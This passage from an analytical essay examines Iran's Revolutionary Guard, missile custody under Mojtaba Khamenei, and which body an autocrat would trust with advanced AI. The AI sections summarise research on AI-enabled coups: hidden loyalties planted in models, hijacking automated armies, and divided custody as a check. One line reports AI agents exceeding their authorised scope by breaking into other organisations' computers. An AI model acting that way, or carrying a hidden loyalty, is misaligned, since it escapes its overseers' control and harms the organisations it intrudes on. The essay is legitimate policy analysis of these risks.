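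If counterbalancing worked, it preserved the Leader's office while his personal authority shrank. This is a mild form of the guardianship dilemma, since the Guard had helped choose the Leader and had no need to overthrow him.

### What the missiles contributed

Missile custody probably had little to do with Mojtaba's selection. To intimidate clerics, commanders needed to know where the clerics and their families lived and to have men who could visit them. The Guard's intelligence service and the Basij could provide both without the missiles.

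The careers of the four men who reportedly pressed the assembly also suggest that the missiles are not a major source of political power inside Iran. Vahidi had run Guard intelligence and the Quds Force, and was the Guard's deputy commander during the crackdown of January 2026. Taeb had led the Basij and then Guard intelligence. Jafari prepared the Guard's ground forces to suppress protests. Ghalibaf commanded the air arm, but he left it in 2000 to run the police. Majid Mousavi, who commands the missiles, is not one of the four and is on none of the lists of six. One would expect him to be included if the missiles brought that kind of power.

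Mojtaba's network also included men in internal security. According to NDTV's *At 17, Mojtaba Khamenei Built Network That Made Him Iran's Supreme Leader*, Hossein Nejat, another veteran of Mojtaba's wartime division, led the unit that protected Ali Khamenei for ten years. Nejat later became deputy head of the Guard's security command for Tehran, which defends the capital against uprisings and coups.

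Wealth probably mattered too, though less directly. Mojtaba had long been close to the men who ran the Guard's business empire, so they had reason to expect he would leave it alone. None of the reports about the assembly mentions bribes.

The missiles better explain the Guard's influence since March. By one account, its generals claim to have saved the regime from collapse, and the strikes on Israel and the Gulf states must be a large part of that claim. A council deciding whether to fight on also has to listen to the officers who would fire the missiles. But the Guard's navy and its control of the Strait of Hormuz give Vahidi similar influence. If the army had held the missiles in February and the Guard had held everything else, the Guard would have had less standing in wartime, but the clerics would have faced the same visitors.

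### What would settle it

The clearest sign that the Guard still obeys the Leader would be the dismissal of a senior Guard commander against the Guard's wishes. Ali Khamenei was able to remove Taeb in 2022, but Mojtaba is not known to have done anything comparable. Even a dismissal could mislead outsiders, because one faction might use Mojtaba's name to get rid of a rival. Protests in Guard-linked media, or evidence that the other security chiefs learned of the decision only afterwards, would make it more likely that the decision was Mojtaba's own.

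| If this happened | The Guard serves the Leader | The Guard rules through him | A cartel rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decree dismisses Vahidi and the Guard objects | He leaves | He stays, or a new decree restores him | He leaves if enough of the others want it |
| The Leader rejects a policy that ten council members back | The council drops it | It goes ahead if the Guard wants it | The members bargain again |
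| Vahidi wants to resume full-scale war and most of the six do not | The Leader decides | The war resumes | It does not resume |
| The Leader dies | Policy depends on his successor | The Guard picks another figurehead | The members fight over the choice |

Routine government acts would be weaker evidence. A new decree promoting a Guard officer or another written message would fit all three views. A verified public appearance would show that Mojtaba is alive and able to speak, but he would still need to overrule somebody to show that the Guard obeys him.

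Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch in Israeli military intelligence, told Ynet that the question is whether Iran is turning into a junta or Mojtaba will gather power as his father did. Mojtaba's father also started from a weak position in 1989 and took years to dominate the system. The lack of any known dismissal in nine months, most of them in wartime, is therefore only modest evidence that Mojtaba can't control the Guard.

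## Which body an autocrat would trust with advanced AI

Mojtaba Khamenei, or any other autocrat, may one day have AI systems that can do much of the work of soldiers, police and intelligence analysts, and would have to decide who runs them. The three explanations for the Guard's missiles lead to different predictions about that choice. No published study appears to examine which body inside an autocracy gets custody of advanced AI, so these predictions are inferences from one country's handling of a different technology. A ruler would have more reason to control who holds AI than who holds missiles, because AI is much more useful for seizing power at home, but that control would also be harder to keep because AI is easier to copy.

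Custody of AI is also more complicated. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. To run it, an organisation needs the weights and enough specialised computer chips. Whoever can retrain the model or rewrite its standing instructions can change what it does. A ruler could give the weights, the chips and the authority to change the model to one organisation or split them among several.

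### Three predictions

The coup explanation predicts that the ruler will give advanced AI to the security force he trusts most. In Iran that would be the Guard, or a unit within it such as the one that protects the Leader. The prediction is firmer for AI than for missiles, because plotters could use AI in a coup.

The war explanation predicts that whoever builds a system or uses it first will keep it. The Guard found the missile suppliers, trained the crews and built the bases, and nobody transferred the missiles to another force afterwards. An AI system could likewise stay with the cyber unit, police force or company that first made it work, even if the ruler trusts another body more.

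The guardianship dilemma predicts that a cautious ruler will divide custody of an advanced AI system or keep it in his own office. He might let the Guard operate armed drones while another organisation controls their software and approves any changes to it. A weak ruler could not impose either arrangement, because his strongest force would take the system. To outsiders, that would look the same as a trusting ruler handing it over.

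### How AI differs from missiles

| Property | Ballistic missiles | Advanced AI | Likely effect on custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Someone has to build each one | Weights copy easily, but chips do not | One body finds it harder to keep a monopoly |
| People needed | Crews, technicians and guards at many sites | Possibly very few | The loyalty of each operator matters more |
| Use in seizing power at home | Small | Potentially large | The ruler has more reason to choose custodians for loyalty |
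| Maker | The defence ministry and the Guard | Mostly private firms, often foreign | An outsider may keep some control |
| Acting outside its orders | It can malfunction, but has no aims | It can take steps nobody authorised | A loyal custodian may not be enough |

Iran got its first Scuds in 1984 and took until 1998 to test a missile that could reach Israel. AI capabilities spread much faster, partly because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

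The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the gap would be nearer eight months. The post also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

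All of these figures are short by the standards of weapons programmes. An army denied the ruler's best system could download one almost as good within a year. It would still need chips to run it, and sanctions make those hard for anyone in Iran to get. A ruler who wanted a monopoly would therefore do better to control the data centres than the model weights.

AI could also reduce the number of people needed to use force. The Aerospace Force has about 15,000 personnel. According to Vision of Humanity, the 2026 Global Peace Index cites a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At that ratio, 50 operators could direct 10,000 drones, although other people would have to load, charge and repair them. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes a December 2024 attack in which a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions using ground robots and drones,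 with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Soldiers still piloted the machines from elsewhere, so the robots did more to protect the attackers than to replace them.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own models internally, argues that AI systems that exceed top human experts at tasks such as persuasion, military command and hacking could make a coup easier to organise. A few people with such systems could attempt what used to take many conspirators, and a small plot is more likely to stay secret. Ballistic missiles do not give plotters a comparable advantage.

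It is less clear how much AI helps a ruler stop plots. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, says that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but questions whether it can predict and prevent dissent on a large scale. A system that is good at following known opponents might still miss a general who has never said anything disloyal. However, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems in different kinds of regime, finds that the features that help authoritarian rule do not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI. Which body controls the AI could therefore matter well before AI can replace soldiers.

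The makers of AI vary more than the makers of missiles. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, police in Xinjiang, China, developed their own system for identifying security threats, while public-private partnerships in Russia developed the Moscow Metro's face-recognition payment system. Iran's military and cyber units also use foreign products, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to write malicious code, improve phishing messages and do military research, according to Iran International's *Iran's military increasingly turns to ChatGPT and other AI tools* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

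When the Guard uses an American company's model, the company keeps custody of it. In 2024 OpenAI found hackers affiliated with the Guard using ChatGPT to prepare attacks on water, manufacturing and energy systems, and it published a list of what they had asked. Such a supplier can read its customer's questions and close the account, whereas North Korea had no comparable control over a Scud after delivering it.

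AI can also act outside its orders. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope, including by breaking into other organisations' computers. A ruler deciding who should control AI therefore has to consider whether the operators will obey him, as he would with missile crews, and also whether the AI will follow the operators' orders.

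### What *AI-Enabled Coups* argues

The most detailed account of how AI could change coups is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Anyone seizing power has needed other people, such as soldiers to fight and officials to run the state afterwards, and those people can refuse. The report argues that AI that can do their jobs removes that obstacle. It uses "coup" to cover illegal power grabs by sitting leaders as well as attempts to remove a ruler.

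It identifies three dangers. The first is that a leader could have military and government AI built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. The second is hidden loyalty, where someone with access to a system's training could make it behave normally until a crisis and then serve him. If that system helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, where a few company executives or officials have much better AI for planning, hacking or weapons design than anyone who might stop them.

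Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly worried about countries with constitutional limits on their leaders, but their argument also applies to a ruler who has already escaped those limits. He wants AI systems that are loyal to him personally, but has to fear that the people who build and run them will give them hidden loyalties or gain exclusive access to them. A Guard engineer training a model for the Leader's office, for example, could secretly make it favour the Guard's commander.

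A hidden loyalty in an AI model would be harder to detect than disloyalty in a missile brigade, where an attached cleric can question the officers and report his doubts about them. Questioning the model would tell a cleric little, and researchers do not yet have a test that reliably rules out a hidden loyalty. The ruler would have to rely on other engineers to inspect the work, and they might be disloyal too.

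The report recommends technical audits for hidden loyalties, rules against using AI to help with coups, and sharing access to powerful systems among several bodies that can check one another. For an autocrat, sharing access would be a form of counterbalancing. It would protect him from a single disloyal custodian but also prevent him from using the system in secret against the bodies that shared it.

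### Whether AI could replace the guards

An AI that could fight for the ruler and had no wish to rule would seem to solve the guardianship dilemma. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a study of how AI could slowly weaken people's influence over institutions, argues that security forces now limit governments because they can overthrow a government, let it fall or refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken all these limits.

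Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expect authoritarian governments to want autonomous weapons because these would reduce their dependence on soldiers who might one day challenge them and give them more central control over operations. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that advanced AI could give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups less likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots and uses them to suppress uprisings.

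In Iran, a force of AI-controlled machines could do the job that now takes the Guard's ground troops and the Basij. The Leader would no longer have to wonder whether his men would fire on a crowd, or buy their loyalty with companies and contracts. But no ruler has yet replaced his guards with machines, so nobody knows whether it would work.

An autocrat who replaces his guard with AI would still have to trust whoever runs it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. Insiders could insert secret instructions, and foreign hackers or people at the companies that built the force could take control of it. Hacking an automated army could give an attacker the use of it, whereas bombing a missile base only destroys missiles. This should worry Iran's leaders in particular, since Israeli agents have already penetrated their nuclear programme.

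The ruler might still be better off, because he would have fewer people to watch. Suppose five administrators can each redirect the system, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of betraying him in a given year. The chance that at least one betrays him that year is 9.6 percent. If redirecting the system requires two of them to act together, the chance that enough of them betray him falls to about 0.4 percent. These numbers are invented, and colleagues who share an office are unlikely to decide independently. The ruler also needs someone to build the two-person control and tell him truthfully whether it works. Ali Khamenei similarly depended on advisers to inform him about foreign threats.

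*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because machines can only simulate loyalty and automation will leave more citizens unemployed and disaffected. The loyalty argument is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler needs his guards to obey him and may not care whether they are devoted. Devotion does help when orders are unclear or communications fail, as communications may have for some Iranian units in March 2026. The argument about disaffected citizens depends on whether the machines can control them.

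A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the Forethought report, makes a better objection. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. A ruler who had disbanded his human guards would be in the same position. If he kept enough guards to stop the machines, they might also be able to remove him.

The transition would also be dangerous. De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new armed force, which suggests that a ruler's existing guards might act before the machines were ready. The Guard would have more to lose from an automated rival than the army lost when the Guard was founded. A ruler in Mojtaba Khamenei's position might therefore introduce the new systems through the Guard, even if he eventually wanted to depend on it less. In that case, the Guard's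 early custody of the systems would be little evidence of his long-term plans.

### Who runs AI in Iran

Iran is a long way from having an automated army. Filterwatch's *Control Over Innovation* (2025) quotes the communications minister, who said in April 2025 that Iran was investing less than $50 million in AI, against about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia. Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a threat analysis by a US security company, cites figures of roughly $80 million to $100 million and warns that official conversions into dollars are unreliable. All these figures for Iran are a tiny fraction of the $8 billion in its own AI plan.

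The Leader's closest formal connection to AI policy is the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which answers only to him and approves the national AI strategy. In 2022 the council created an AI commission with officials from every branch of the armed forces, the General Staff, the Leader's office and the ministries of intelligence and higher education. Both the Guard and the regular army have a place on the commission.

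Civilian politicians have been fighting over the rest. A National AI Organization under the president opened in July 2024. In May 2025 the government shelved it in favour of an AI headquarters under the vice-president for science, and four days later parliament backed the outline of a bill to revive it. Parliament then approved a national body under the president's supervision, Sultanli (2025) reported that October in *Iran Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Center*. The president would appoint its head, according to IMNA's *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision*.

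The headquarters has also approved an AI roadmap at a meeting where First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref spoke, according to the state news agency IRNA. In *Vice President*, an official report from CISTC, Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, calls his office the main authority on AI policy, though he has an interest in saying so. None of these accounts gives the Guard the deciding role.

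Universities and private companies do much of the civilian research. More than 100 professors and researchers worked with Sharif University of Technology to build Iran's national AI platform on open-source software. Sharif is under sanctions for its links to both the Guard and the defence ministry, so its work may reach either. The 2026 strikes damaged the platform. Afshin's office planned to rebuild it with help from private firms, according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*, a state media report.

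Filterwatch considers the judiciary the most advanced user of AI in the Iranian state. The judiciary's system for reviewing court decisions draws on more than 110 million rulings. One of the companies working on the national platform also makes face and licence-plate recognition systems. The security services could presumably gain access to such tools whoever owned them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* finds that administrative and military systems merge repeatedly across regimes. A civilian body's formal ownership of a system is therefore weak evidence about who could use it in a crisis.

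Recorded Future judges that the Guard is "likely leading the charge" on military AI, partly because it has its own research organisation, but the same report says that each service of the regular army has one too. The report also cites a claim in state media that the Guard's navy led the development of 2,600 pieces of AI-enhanced equipment. The army has made similar claims. In January 2025 it received 1,000 drones, including a version of the long-range Arash that Iranian television said could find its target without guidance from a command centre. Recorded Future found little independent evidence that AI worked in either force's weapons.

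Officials have made bigger claims since the 2026 war began. In Tehran Times' *AI has enhanced Iran's intelligence and targeting capabilities*, Hossein Taeb, the head of the Basij, says AI has improved missile accuracy and the detection of ships near the Strait of Hormuz. He attributes these improvements to its use in the Guard's naval and aerospace forces and in other branches of the armed forces. As a Guard veteran, he had little reason to credit other branches unless they were using AI too.

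Mojtaba Khamenei has also encouraged the use of AI outside the Guard. The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026) reports that in October he urged the police, who do much of the work of keeping order at home, to make "purposeful use of artificial intelligence in data analysis". He was bound to talk about the police during National Police Week, but he would not have encouraged them to adopt AI if he wanted only the Guard to have it.

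The Guard may well have Iran's best military AI, but there is no public evidence that it has a monopoly or that anyone has tried to keep AI from the army. This fits the war explanation, in which each body keeps what it builds or adopts. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the Leader has little reason to restrict today's tools because they are cheap, available abroad and not very dangerous to him. Who uses chatbots to improve phishing messages is therefore poor evidence of who would control an automated police force.

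### Evidence that would distinguish the predictions

We will learn the most about which service a ruler trusts by seeing which ones get AI when it first becomes capable enough to help someone seize Tehran. Until then, the ruler can give it to every service without much risk.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The most trusted security force gets custody | The ruler moves a working system from the army to that force, or denies the army systems it could easily run | The army gets equally capable systems, including armed drones stationed near the capital |
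| Whoever builds or first uses the system keeps it | A police unit or company keeps control after a more trusted body asks for it | The ruler takes the system away once it becomes politically useful |
| A cautious ruler divides custody or keeps it himself | One body operates the system, another controls its software, and the ruler's office has to approve changes | A secure ruler gives one force the weights, the chips and the right to retrain the model, with no outside inspection |

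Besides studying organisation charts, investigators would need to find out who holds the administrator passwords, who can shut down the data centre and whether the ruler has engineers who do not report to the force they inspect. A nominally divided system would give him little protection if Guard veterans ran every part of it.

If the Guard builds a system and keeps it, both the coup and war explanations fit. If the army or a private company builds it first, a later transfer to the Guard would support the coup explanation, particularly if the Guard had no experience with the system and the move delayed its use. If the army or company kept it even though the ruler was strong enough to take it away, that would support the war explanation.

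Iran may never provide a clear test, because it has little money for AI and an unusually powerful Guard. Researchers could learn more by comparing several autocracies, some where the army built the first systems and others where the police or private firms did. They would need to record how secure each ruler was before he chose who would control the AI, so that they could distinguish rulers who trusted their guards from those who were afraid to refuse them.
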